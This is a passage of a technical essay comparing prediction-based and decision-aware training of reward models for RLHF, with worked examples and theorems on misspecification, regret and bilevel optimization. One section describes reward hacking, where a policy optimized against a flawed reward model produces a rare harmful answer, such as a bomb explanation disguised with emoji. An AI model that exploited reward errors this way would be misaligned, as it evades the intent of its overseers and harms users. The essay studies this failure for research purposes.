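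The jump arises because the theorems hold the misspecification fixed and let n grow, so any positive δ, however small, eventually outweighs terms that shrink like 1/n. They don't show which method is better at the n a developer actually has. The argument that developers should train reward models for decisions because the models are "always misspecified" applies the result for misspecified models as though n were infinite.

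In their 2025 paper, Elmachtoub and colleagues set out to close this gap. They expand the regret into terms of decreasing size:

fit-then-optimize: κ_fit + g · (θ̂ − θ^KL) + a term of order 1/n

integrated training: κ_int + 0 + a term of order 1/n

Here g is the slope of the true cost at θ^KL, and the estimation error it multiplies is of order 1/√n. Integrated training has no such term because θ* minimizes the true cost, so the slope there is zero. In a misspecified family the slope at θ^KL is usually not zero, so an estimation error can make the decision either better or worse. In large samples these effects average out to zero, so they make the regret more variable without changing its mean.

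Integrated training has two advantages over fitting first and optimizing afterwards, together called its "universal double benefit". Its constant term is never higher, and it avoids the extra variability of order 1/√n. "Universal" means that neither advantage can become a disadvantage, although both disappear when the model family is correctly specified.

Neither method always has the smaller 1/n term. Two methods can have nearly the same residual regret even when the model describes the data badly, so the analysis of this term uses a second measure of misspecification, B₀. It bounds how much the true and fitted distributions can differ in the curvature and variability of the log-likelihood and the cost, and it can be zero if the model family contains the true distribution. If B₀ is below a threshold that depends on the problem, fit-then-optimize still has the smaller 1/n term. That advantage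 therefore survives a little misspecification, but it lowers the total regret only if it outweighs any disadvantage in the larger terms.

The paper also compares the chances that each method's regret exceeds a given threshold. In the newsvendor problem with the wrong standard deviations, the residual regret is 6.8 for integrated training and 7.6 for fit-then-optimize. With enough data, integrated training therefore almost certainly ends up below a threshold of 7.2, and fit-then-optimize almost certainly ends up above it. But when misspecification is slight, fit-then-optimize is less likely to exceed a much higher threshold, up to an error that vanishes with more data. A planner could reasonably accept a slightly worse typical result to reduce the risk of an extremely large regret.

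These bounds hold at any sample size, but they are only informative for small models. One of their error terms grows like q^(9/4)/√n, where q is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. With 100 parameters, and ignoring constants, n must be about a billion before that term falls below 1. Until then the bound is uninformative, because it limits a difference between probabilities, which can never exceed 1. For a reward model with billions of parameters, the expansion identifies the sources of each method's regret but doesn't give a usable estimate of its size.

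### Misspecification against sampling noise

Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, remove the jump by letting the misspecification shrink as the data grow. They start from a distribution inside the family and tilt it, for example by multiplying its density by exp(t · u(z)) and rescaling, where u determines which outcomes z become more likely and t determines by how much. They set t = n^(−α) to keep misspecification and sampling noise comparable in size, so that neither disappears from the analysis merely because n is large. This scaling is a mathematical device and doesn't imply that collecting more data reduces misspecification in practice.

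Sampling noise moves the decision by an amount of order 1/√n, while misspecification moves it by an amount of order n^(−α). Regret grows with the square of these errors, which gives three regimes:

| Regime | Rate α | What dominates the regret | Methods from lowest regret to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | above 1/2 | sampling noise | fit-then-optimize, integrated training, SAA |
| Balanced | exactly 1/2 | neither | depends on the problem |
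| Severe | between 0 and 1/2 | misspecification | SAA, integrated training, fit-then-optimize |

The methods can tie in the mild and severe regimes, and some directions of misspecification barely affect the decision. In the balanced regime, expected regret is the sum of a noise term and a bias term, where bias is the systematic error that misspecification causes. Fit-then-optimize has the least noise and the most bias, and SAA has the most noise and no bias. Integrated training falls between them on both, so it can have the lowest total regret.

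Lan and colleagues found this in their own newsvendor experiment. They made each unsold unit cost 5 and each missed sale cost 1, and gave the model the correct standard deviation of 1. They tilted the true demand in two directions, with α set to 2, 0.5 and 0.1. In both directions, fit-then-optimize had the lowest regret at α = 2, integrated training at α = 0.5, and SAA at α = 0.1.

A calculation with the earlier five-product problem shows where the lines fall. In their 2023 paper, Elmachtoub and colleagues also varied how wrong the standard deviations were. Let the model's standard deviation for product j be 1 + m(5 − j). The model is right when m = 0, and m = 1 gives the badly misspecified version. For small m and large n, the expected regrets are approximately:

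| Method | Due to misspecification | Due to sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fit-then-optimize | 21.0 m² | 0.75/n |
| Integrated training | 15.9 m² | 1.67/n |
| SAA | 0 | 8.34/n |

Integrated training beats fit-then-optimize when m exceeds about 0.42/√n, and SAA beats integrated training when m exceeds about 0.65/√n. With 100 days of records, integrated training is the best of the three only for m between 0.042 and 0.065. Below that range the shop should fit first, and above it the shop should drop the model and use SAA. The range would be wider if θ could offset more of the error, and it would have no upper end if the shop could not use SAA. The experiments showed the same gradual reversal. Fit-then-optimize was best when the model was nearly right, and as the model got worse, more data stopped reducing the regret of the two methods that used the model.

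### What "inevitable" misspecification implies

If misspecification is inevitable, t is not zero, but whether it should change how developers train depends on how t compares with 1/√n. Ignoring constants, a misspecification of 0.01 starts to matter at about 10,000 data points, and one of 0.001 at about a million. The constants can shift these figures considerably. In the five-product problem, for example, integrated training is better from about 1,800 data points when m = 0.01.

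The case for integrated training therefore gets stronger as developers collect more data for the same model family, if δ is positive. It tends to get weaker when they switch to a larger family, which usually reduces misspecification but leaves more parameters to estimate. Sampling noise scales roughly as √(q/n) when n data points determine q parameters. If q is 1,000, a misspecification of 0.01 starts to matter only at about 10 million data points. Nobody knows what value of q to use for a reward model. The total number of parameters is surely too high, because many of them have no separate effect on the scores. The right value may also depend on the training procedure as well as the network.

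We can apply this yardstick to preference data using votes from Chatbot Arena. Xing estimated, after correcting for noise, that Bradley–Terry misfits these votes by 0.0013 bits per vote. A small tilt of size t produces a misfit of about t²/2 nats when u is scaled to have a variance of 1, and one bit is 0.69 nats, so t is about 0.04 here. A tilt of that size would matter from roughly 550 votes if only a few parameters were involved. Both Xing and Bakshi's group had far more votes than that, so the Arena's scores appear to be well inside the severe regime.

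Yet when Bakshi's group corrected for the misfit, the order of the leaderboard barely changed, so someone using it to choose a language model would usually have made the same choice either way. In the severe regime, misspecification outweighs noise, but it may still do little harm, and δ may not be positive.

### Linear objectives

The results so far assume that the cost function is smooth and curved around the best decision, but many planning problems are linear. For example, the time a driver spends on a route is the sum of the times on its roads, so only the expected time on each road matters. Elmachtoub and colleagues report that Hu, Kallus and Mao (2022) studied linear problems in which the planner also observes some context. They found that fit-then-optimize can converge much faster than integrated training when the model family is correctly specified. In smooth problems, both methods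 have regret of order 1/n and differ only in the constant.

Fitting first can do so well in linear problems because small estimation errors often don't change the decision. Suppose one response is worth 1 point more than any other. If every estimated reward is off by less than half a point, full maximization still returns that response, and the regret is zero. Errors cause regret only when they change which response ranks first. How quickly regret falls therefore depends on how often the best options are nearly tied, and a method that estimates rewards efficiently picks the wrong response less often.

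Choosing a policy to maximize average reward is a linear problem, since the average is the sum of each response's reward times its probability. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning adds curvature, so the policy changes a little with every change in the rewards. Full maximization is therefore like the route problem, while penalized reinforcement learning is closer to the newsvendor problem. If a family of reward models were exactly right, prediction training could have an especially large advantage under full maximization. But when the reward models are misspecified, the gap can be positive even in a linear problem, as it is in the four-response case.

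### Finding θ* in practice

The theorems also assume that integrated training finds θ*, or comes very close. *Contextual Optimization Under Model Misspecification* (ICML 2025) treats this as a serious difficulty because the loss that integrated training is meant to minimize can be both non-smooth and non-convex. The paper proposes a surrogate, a loss that is easier to minimize and still leads to good decisions. Its theoretical guarantees cover misspecified families, whereas existing methods mostly address families that contain the truth.

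The four-response case shows both difficulties. Under full maximization, only the sign of θ affects the regret. As θ decreases from its fitted value of 0.12, the regret stays constant until θ crosses zero, then drops at once. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes θ in whichever direction reduces the loss, would therefore have no slope to follow from the fitted value.

Softening the optimizer removes the step. Suppose the system chooses among the four responses with probabilities proportional to exp(θx/β), as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would if all four were equally likely at the start. The average true value then varies smoothly with θ/β. It peaks at about 1.03 when θ/β is near 0.75, falls to 0.84 near −1, and climbs back toward 1 as θ/β becomes very negative. The best θ is now positive because the optimizer has changed. Developers who started at θ/β = −2 and kept moving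 uphill would move away from this better solution. Fitting the same reward model by maximum likelihood avoids both the step and the risk of climbing toward a worse solution.

Some integrated losses are easier to minimize. In the five-product newsvendor problem without a limit on the total order, Elmachtoub and colleagues found the exact best θ by linear programming. With the limit, they tried every value of θ from 2 to 4 in steps of 0.01, which takes 201 trials. A grid with 201 values for each of four parameters would need more than 1.6 billion. Developers of large reward models would have to rely on gradients or a surrogate, and any regret added by an imperfect search must be subtracted from δ. If the search adds more than δ, fitting first gives the better decision even with unlimited data.

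## Reward errors that do not change behavior

A reward model can be wrong about every response and still lead the optimizer to the best available policy. Critics of decision-aware training can therefore accept that every reward model is misspecified but argue that this matters only when it changes the decision. Some errors are certainly harmless, because some different reward functions always induce the same policy.

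### Rewards that induce the same policy

Suppose a reward model scores every response to a prompt q too high by the same amount c(q), which may vary between prompts. Best-of-n sampling compares responses to the same prompt, so it still picks the same response. The KL-penalized policy doesn't change either, because exp(c(q)/β) multiplies every term and the normalizing factor Z(q) cancels it. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that c(q) also cancels from the comparison probabilities, so human comparisons leave undetermined exactly the part of the reward that doesn't affect the optimal policy. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the shift can still influence how much a system explores during training.

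Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change any rankings, so best-of-n is again unaffected. For the KL-penalized policy, it has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Developers who choose β by trial and error will therefore compensate for a wrong scale without noticing. If β instead stays at 0.5, doubling the rewards means that a one-point advantage multiplies the odds by 55 rather than 7.4.

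For systems that act over many steps, potential shaping is another way to change the reward without changing which policy is best. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for an action that takes the system from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay. For a delivery robot, Φ could be minus the distance to the destination, so the robot gets more reward for moving toward it than for moving away. Over a whole route, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. This changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

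Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, positive rescaling and redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. When a language model gives a single answer to a prompt, this means the two functions can differ only by a constant for each prompt and one positive scale for all prompts.

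Ordinary measures of error do not account for these equivalences. Skalse and Abate (2024) note that a reward function and its negative can be arbitrarily close if all the rewards are tiny, even though they rank policies in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand can move it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies.

### How the optimizer decides which errors matter

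| Optimizer | Changes to the reward that leave the policy the same |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, β fixed | Adding a constant for each prompt |
| The same, with β adjusted to match | Also multiplying all rewards by one positive number |
| Best-of-n sampling | Any change that keeps the ranking of responses to each prompt |
| Full maximization | Any change that keeps the top response to each prompt |

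Each row allows every change that the rows above it allow and more, so a change that is harmless in one row can be harmful in a higher one.

Suppose π_ref gives three responses to a prompt equally often. A good one has a true value of 2, an adequate one 1 and a dangerous one −10. The reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0, so it ranks them correctly. Under best-of-n with n = 8, the user sees the dangerous response only if all eight samples are dangerous, which happens about once in 6,600 prompts, the same rate as with the true values. Under reinforcement learning with β = 1, the policy gives the dangerous response 9% of the time, and the average true value of its responses is 0.67. If developers had used the true values, the policy would give the dangerous response about 1 time in 220,000, and the average would be 1.73. The reward model would get a perfect score on a test of ranking accuracy,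 but its likelihood would be poor because it predicts that annotators will choose the adequate response over the dangerous one only 73% of the time.

Developers can make reinforcement learning less sensitive to such errors. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each score with the share of π_ref's responses to the same prompt that it beats, counting a tie as half. This share depends only on the ranking, so no increasing transformation of the scores changes it. However, training then can't account for how bad a response is. In the example above, the dangerous response gets a score of 1/6 whether it is worth −10 or 0.9.

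Balashankar and colleagues also prove that when users receive the best of n samples from the trained language model, the ideal reward for training it is a transformed version of the original, and the transformation depends on how developers sample the responses. Suitable transformations improved win rates by up to 3–8% in their experiments. Training on a reward that differs from the true one can therefore be the best choice for a particular optimizer.

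The path of training matters as well as its endpoint. Shang and colleagues study policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. A response that scores below the average generally doesn't gain probability, so how low it scores makes little difference. But an error can still do harm even if the reward model ranks the best response first. If π_ref often gives a poor response and the reward model gives it a middling score, training can stall with the policy still giving that response often.

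A correct score can cause the same problem. In one of their simulations, the best response was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Training on these true scores first concentrated the policy on the mediocre response and then stalled. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

### An error can be costly without favoring either method

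Saying that an error doesn't matter can mean that prediction training leads to the best available decision (κ_fit = 0), or only that decision-aware training would do no better (δ = 0). The first implies the second because κ_int lies between 0 and κ_fit, but the converse is false because both methods can have the same nonzero loss.

The case with four responses and one parameter shows the difference. The true values at x = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0 and 2, the reward model is r = θx, and the optimizer fully maximizes it. Only the true value at x = 3 changes from row to row:

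| True value of x = 3 | Prediction training returns | κ_fit | κ_int | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | x = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | x = 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | x = 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | x = 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

With a value of 2.5, the straight line is still the wrong shape and still misranks x = 0 and x = 1, but these errors do no harm because x = 3 is the best response. With a value of 1.5, the best response is x = 2, but a straight line can select only x = 0 or x = 3. Both methods select x = 3, the better of the two. Changing the training method would not recover any of the resulting loss of 0.5.

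The methods differ only when the value of x = 3 lies between about 0.37 and 1. Above 1, x = 3 is the better of the two responses that the family can return, and prediction training chooses it. Below 0.37, the fitted slope is negative, so prediction training correctly chooses x = 0. In between, prediction training still chooses x = 3 although x = 0 is better, and δ equals 1 minus the value of x = 3, which can be as high as 0.63. The reward model is misspecified in all three ranges, so we can infer little about δ from misspecification alone.

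When δ is zero and κ is not, the natural remedy is a more flexible reward model. Adding an x² term lets the model peak at x = 2. If x = 3 is worth 1.5, decision-aware training can then return the best response, but maximum likelihood fits roughly r = 0.1x², which still rises from x = 2 to x = 3, so its regret remains 0.5. δ has therefore gone from 0 to 0.5, even though the more flexible family is closer to the truth. Developers can't assume that larger reward models will make the choice of training method less important, even if they predict better.

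### Errors that nearly cancel

In problems where the decision varies smoothly, misspecification rarely costs exactly nothing, but it can cost very little. Lan and colleagues work out when this happens. As in their analysis of the balance between misspecification and noise, the true distribution is a member of the model family tilted in a direction u by a small amount t. The resulting systematic error in a method's decision is proportional to

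b = the average of u(z) · ( I_method(z) − I_SAA(z) ),

where I(z) is the method's influence function, which measures how far its decision moves when outcome z becomes slightly more common. SAA, which uses no model, has no such bias. A method that does use a model has one only if it reacts differently from SAA to the outcomes that the tilt has made more or less common, and these differences can cancel.

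They cancel for both fit-then-optimize and integrated training if u is a combination of the model's score functions, the derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to each parameter. Lan and colleagues call such directions "approximately impactless". The true distribution is outside the family, but to a first approximation it resembles a member that ordinary fitting can find. This condition on u does not depend on the costs of the decision.

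In their example, the model assumes a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, while the true density is proportional to (1 + tz)e^(−z²/2), or zero where that would be negative. The true density is not normal for any positive t. Suppose z is demand at a shop that loses 1 on each unsold unit and 5 on each missed sale, and t = 0.1. Average demand is then 0.1 higher than at t = 0, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the mean rises by the same amount. If the shop relies on the fitted model, it orders only about 0.005 units too many.

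An error in the assumed spread of demand is different because no change in the mean has the same effect. That is why wrong standard deviations were so expensive in the five-product problem. Lan and colleagues' result covers problems without context, so it doesn't directly apply to reward models that score responses to many prompts.

A result from 2026 shows how harmless errors drop out of the training signal itself. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, consider a planner who predicts a vector of costs, ĉ, when the true costs are c. The planner minimizes the predicted cost plus a known convex term, subject to linear constraints. Training on squared error moves the prediction directly against the error, ĉ − c. Lee and colleagues prove that the gradient of the regret is

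P(ĉ − c), with P = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Jᵀ(JH⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹JH⁻¹,

where H is the curvature of the convex term and J contains the constraints that currently bind. The matrix P rescales the error by the curvature and then projects it onto the directions in which the constraints allow the decision to move. Any part of the error that points in another direction disappears.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty fits this framework if the penalty counts as part of the true value. The policy is the decision, the penalty supplies the curvature, and the only binding constraint is that the probabilities add up to one. Let e(y) be the amount by which the reward model overrates response y, and let ē be the average of e under the induced policy π. The formula becomes

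gradient of the regret with respect to the score of y = π(y) · ( e(y) − ē ) / β.

A constant error has no effect, as it should. An error on a particular response counts in proportion to how often the policy gives that response. In the example with the dangerous response, the gradient is 0.82 for that response, −0.22 for the adequate one and −0.60 for the good one, so a small training step lowers the dangerous response's score and raises the others. The weighting has a drawback when the reward model badly underrates an excellent response. The policy then almost never gives that response, so the gradient for its score is close to zero, even though correcting the score could help a great deal.

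The theorem holds only while the same constraints bind. In linear problems the regret is flat almost everywhere, so Lee and colleagues add an artificial quadratic term to create curvature. In one experiment they looked for the shortest path across a 5×5 grid, predicting the cost of each edge with a linear model although the true costs were polynomials of the features. With polynomials of degree 2, the average regret was 0.14% for squared-error training and 0.10% for their method. With degree 8, where the linear model was much further from the truth, it was 15.4% and 4.2%. Most of the prediction error was therefore harmless at degree 2, but at degree 8 much of it led to worse paths that could be avoided by training differently.

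### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

The equivalences between rewards also determine how wrong developers can be about how people choose and still infer an equivalent reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers people's reward from what they do. Skalse and Abate ask which false assumptions about human choice still yield an equivalent reward when data are unlimited.

Developers can fairly safely assume Boltzmann rationality if they only need the right optimal policy. The inferred reward has the correct optimal policies as long as people take every action at least sometimes and take the best actions most often. Their choice probabilities can otherwise vary in any way. If developers need the correct order of all policies, they can be wrong only about the temperature, which sets how consistently people choose the better option. An algorithm that assumes people always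 act optimally tolerates no misspecification.

Xing's three-response case does not contradict these theorems. In that case, most people prefer the better response in every pair, but the fitted Bradley–Terry reward still ranks the wrong response highest. Skalse and Abate's theorems apply only when the assumed account can reproduce the observed behavior exactly with some reward, and no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce Xing's three preference rates.

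Mistakes about discounting are much more dangerous. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor γ₁ can't distinguish a reward from the same reward plus γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because both imply the same behavior. If the true discount factor is γ₂, part of the addition is harmless shaping, but this much remains:

(γ₁ − γ₂) · Φ(s′).

If the two discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98 and Φ is 1,000 in some state, the remainder is an extra reward of 10 for entering that state. Because Φ has no upper limit, the remainder can be much larger than the real reward even when the two discount factors are nearly equal.

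Skalse and Abate measure the damage on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards put all policies in the same order. They prove that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible when the discount factor, or beliefs about how actions change the environment, are even slightly wrong. Two rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated. These are worst cases, and ruling out implausible rewards in advance might avoid some of them. They also don't arise when a chatbot gives a single answer, since there are no later steps to discount, but they are a greater concern for agents that act over many steps.

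*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of human behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them. Skalse and Abate also observe that the inferred reward need not match people's real intentions if developers only want to imitate their behavior. But imitation is too low a standard for a reward model that stands in for human values while an optimizer searches for better behavior.

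### Low average error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low average error on new data from the same source as its training data does not guarantee that a reward model's errors are harmless. They measure the model's error as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

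For any average error ε and regret L, if some policy has a regret of at least L and everything it does makes up less than a fraction ε of the training data, then some reward model with an average error of at most ε has an optimal policy with a regret of at least L.

The proof constructs a reward model that agrees with the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's behavior, which it rewards very highly. The data contain so little of this behavior that the average error stays small, but optimization leads the policy to produce it. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri imagines a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer with every space replaced by a cat emoji would rarely appear in the training data. If such answers make up one response in 10,000 and the reward model scores them just above a refusal, its average error is about 0.0001, and a policy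 that fully maximizes the reward gives the harmful answer every time.

A small enough average error guarantees low regret if the data include every possible response, but the required error is proportional to the rarest response's share of the data. If a prompt has a million possible responses, that share is at most one in a million, so keeping regret below 10% requires an average error below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range. Fluri and colleagues show that this bound can't be improved by more than a factor of √2. Collecting different data may not help either. If the average error is ε and there are at least 1/ε bad policies whose behavior never overlaps, at least one must have a share of ε or less, whatever data developers collect. For an average error of 1%, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer would be enough.

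With a penalty for moving away from π_ref, full coverage and a small enough error, optimization is certain to improve on π_ref unless π_ref was already optimal for the penalized objective. But for any fixed error and penalty strength, optimization can still fail if the data contain too little of the worst behavior. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this failure result for standard RLHF, in which annotators compare responses drawn from π_ref. It requires every prompt to have a bad response that π_ref gives with very low probability. This condition is likely to hold, because language models concentrate on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

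Even with the penalty, a reward model with a tiny average error can produce a bad policy. Suppose β = 0.5 and π_ref gives a bad response with probability one in a million. For the policy that solves the penalized problem to give this response 90% of the time, the reward model must score it about 8 points above the alternatives. Without the penalty, any advantage would be enough. The average error on responses drawn from π_ref would still be only about 0.00001 points. If the response were a million times rarer, the necessary advantage would rise to about 15 points, but the average error would be about half a million times smaller. This is because the necessary advantage grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity, while the response's weight in the average falls in proportion to its probability.

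Limiting the range of the scores gives more protection. If the highest and lowest scores differ by 4 points and β is 0.5, training can multiply a response's odds by at most e⁸, or about 3,000. A bad response with a probability of one in a million then can't exceed about 0.3%. But bad responses with a combined probability of 1% could still reach 97%, because the same limit applies to their combined odds.

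Fluri and colleagues emphasize that their analysis is worst-case. They show that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but not how likely training is to produce it. They also assume that the optimizer finds the best policy for the reward model, whereas real training may stop long before it finds a one-in-a-million response. For a simplified class of policies trained without a KL penalty, Shang and colleagues prove that, for a limited time, errors confined to sufficiently improbable responses barely affect the policy.

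That guarantee weakens very quickly as training continues. Assume that features have length 1 and the scoring error is as large as possible. For the policy at time 1 (in the theorem's units) to be within 1 percentage point of the one the true reward would produce, the affected responses must start with a combined probability of at most 1 in 2 million. At time 2, the limit falls to 1 in 50 billion. Rare errors are therefore dangerous mainly under strong optimization.

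Shang and colleagues also tested whether knowing which errors are harmless helps predict how well a reward model works. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model to stand in for true value. Ignoring misrankings in which the worse response scored below the policy's average usually made accuracy a better predictor of the gain in true value. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not help consistently. Even the improved measures had correlations below 0.4 with the gain, and some were negative. Developers can't yet tell from a reward model's errors on preference data how many are harmless.

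Fluri and colleagues' theorem weakens the objection that most errors don't matter, but it gives only limited support to decision-aware training. It concerns the regret of a given reward model, which can be high even when δ = 0. The failures it describes also don't require misspecification. A flexible family may contain the true reward, but the data hardly constrain the model on the responses that optimization will produce. Decision-aware training would catch such a failure only if the outer objective were accurate for the strange responses that the policy ends up giving. If developers obtain human judgments of those responses, they can also add those judgments to the comparison data and refit the reward model by maximum likelihood.

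## Training for induced behavior and the measure of true value it needs

Researchers have known since at least 2010 how to search for a reward function by the behavior it produces, provided they can measure how good that behavior is. They can do this for simulated robots and games but mostly not for a language model's answers, and the methods published for RLHF tend to go back to measuring prediction instead of true value.

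### Choosing a reward for what an agent does with it

Designers usually give a learning agent the reward they themselves care about. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a different reward would serve the designer better. Suppose the designer measures success with a function F, which assigns a number to everything an agent does over its lifetime. The optimal reward is

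r* = the reward r with the highest average F(h),

where h is the history that results when the agent learns from r, and the average covers all the environments it might face. If the search includes the reward that simply counts F, the optimal reward can't do worse than that one. Premise 2 rests on the same reasoning.

In one experiment, a simulated agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes, and F counted the food it ate. To eat, it had to find a closed box, open it and eat immediately, before the food escaped. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards and simulated whole lifetimes under each. In the harder version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward gave the agent 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, but it also gave −0.01 for opening a box, compared with −0.05 for ordinary hunger. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening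 empty boxes, so they had already learned how to get the food when it arrived.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, show how much better an agent can do with a reward other than the designer's own. Their simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and could see a worm only when standing on it. With the designer's reward of one point per worm, the bird ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate one every 167 steps. The best reward they found put most of its weight on doing things the bird had not done recently, and the bird then ate one worm every 13 steps. An agent that could remember where it had already looked ate one every 9 steps.

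The designer's reward was exactly right in this case. The bird planned badly because it could not keep track of the worm, and a different reward made up for that. So a limited optimizer is a second reason to train a reward for the behavior it induces, separate from errors in the reward model. This reason gets weaker as optimizers improve. In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The special reward's advantage disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, the most it ever needed.

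### The gradient through the optimizer

Developers can't test every setting of a reward model with billions of parameters, so they would need a gradient that measures how a small change in the reward model's parameters φ changes the true value V of the resulting policy. This is a *bilevel* problem. At the inner level, reinforcement learning finds policy parameters ω that maximize the learned reward r_φ, and at the outer level, developers adjust φ to maximize V.

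*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) applies this to rewards added as hints. A reward given only at the goal is hard to learn from, so designers often add smaller ones along the way, but these can backfire. In one grid world, the agent earned 100 for reaching the goal and a badly chosen bonus of 50 for entering the center, which gave it an incentive to keep circling there. The paper's method learned a reward that penalized entering the center.

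The gradient comes from a short argument. Let G(ω, φ) be the direction in which reinforcement learning pushes the policy's parameters. When training has finished, G = 0. If φ then changes a little, ω has to change as well to keep G at zero, which gives

dω/dφ = −H⁻¹A, with H = ∂G/∂ω and A = ∂G/∂φ.

By the chain rule, the outer gradient is

dV/dφ = −(∂V/∂ω) H⁻¹A.

The formula is hard to compute because H has a row and a column for every parameter of the policy. For a language model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries and take up two million terabytes at two bytes each. Gupta and colleagues avoid storing H by approximating H⁻¹ with a series whose terms only require multiplying H by a vector, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They also start each round of inner training from the previous solution, but the formula is valid only where inner training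 has converged, so every outer step still requires at least some further reinforcement learning.

In CartPole, an agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps. Hints that favored a bad policy reduced the average score to 9 when the designer simply added them to the main reward, while the bilevel method scored 475 with those hints. With good hints, the bilevel method scored 487, only slightly below the 499 for simple addition. In all these tests, the outer objective was the task's main reward, which the simulator supplied exactly.

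For a language model trained with a KL penalty, the formula π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β) offers a shortcut, because it already tells developers how the policy responds to each score. Let v(y) be the true value of response y, and let V be the policy's average, leaving the penalty out. Then

dV/dr(y) = π(y) · ( v(y) − V ) / β.

H no longer appears in this gradient, and the score of a response should rise if the response is better than the policy's average. Apart from the factor 1/β, this is also the gradient for training the policy directly on true values. If every response could have its own independent score, decision-aware training would be an indirect form of reinforcement learning on true value. A reward model is useful only if it generalizes what developers learn from a few evaluated responses to many others, or if it helps a limited optimizer, as in the bird example.

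Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, extend the shortcut to agents that act over many steps and to policies that can't match the formula exactly. They prove that the number of samples needed grows like ε⁻², where ε is the target for the average squared length of the outer gradient. The best earlier result was ε⁻³. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the improvement reduces the number of samples from a million to 10,000. They guarantee only that the gradient becomes small, up to an error that depends on how well the policy can match the formula, so training could still stop at a poor solution where the gradient vanishes.

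*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) avoids H for a different reason. Reinforcement learning is not a convex problem, so H may have no inverse and the gradient above may not exist. The paper's method adjusts the reward and the policy together, and adds a penalty to the outer loss based on how much less learned reward the current policy earns than the best policy for r_φ. This needs only first derivatives. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) also uses only first derivatives, for problems with finitely many states and actions. Decision-aware training still takes a lot of compute, but that no longer looks like the main obstacle to it.

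### Refitting the reward model to the current policy

Another approach needs fewer resources. It keeps the likelihood but changes the comparisons or their weights. As the policy moves away from π_ref, developers can collect new comparisons of its current answers and refit the reward model to those. They can also give more weight to old comparisons between answers the current policy is likely to produce. Reweighting needs no new labels, but it can't help with answers that nobody compared, and a few pairs with very large weights may dominate the fit.

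Both methods use the reward model's limited flexibility to fit the answers that now matter. Whether this improves the decision depends on the case. In the earlier example, the responses x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 have true values 1, 0, 2 and 0.8, the reward model is r = θx, and ordinary fitting leads to x = 3. Suppose the optimizer mostly returns its top response and occasionally the runner-up, and developers refit using only these fresh pairs. They first compare x = 3 with x = 2. Only 23% of annotators prefer x = 3, so θ becomes negative and the policy moves to x = 0. The next comparison is between x = 0 and x = 1, and 73% prefer x = 0, so the policy stays there. Regret has fallen from 1.2 to 1.0, the lowest possible with a reward model of this form.

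If x = 3 is instead worth 1.5, ordinary fitting still leads to x = 3, which is now the best response the family can return. As before, refitting starts by comparing x = 3 with x = 2, and 62% of the comparisons favor x = 2. θ becomes negative, the policy moves to x = 0, and it stays there for the same reason as before. Regret doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. The new comparisons correctly showed that a slightly lower x would be better, but a linear reward that ranks x = 2 above x = 3 must rank x = 0 highest. So a better fit near the current policy does not guarantee a better policy.

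*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that refits the reward model throughout reinforcement learning. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the language model computes while processing an answer. After each policy update, R2M retrains only the small part of the reward model that reads these states and produces the score. This adds little computation to training.

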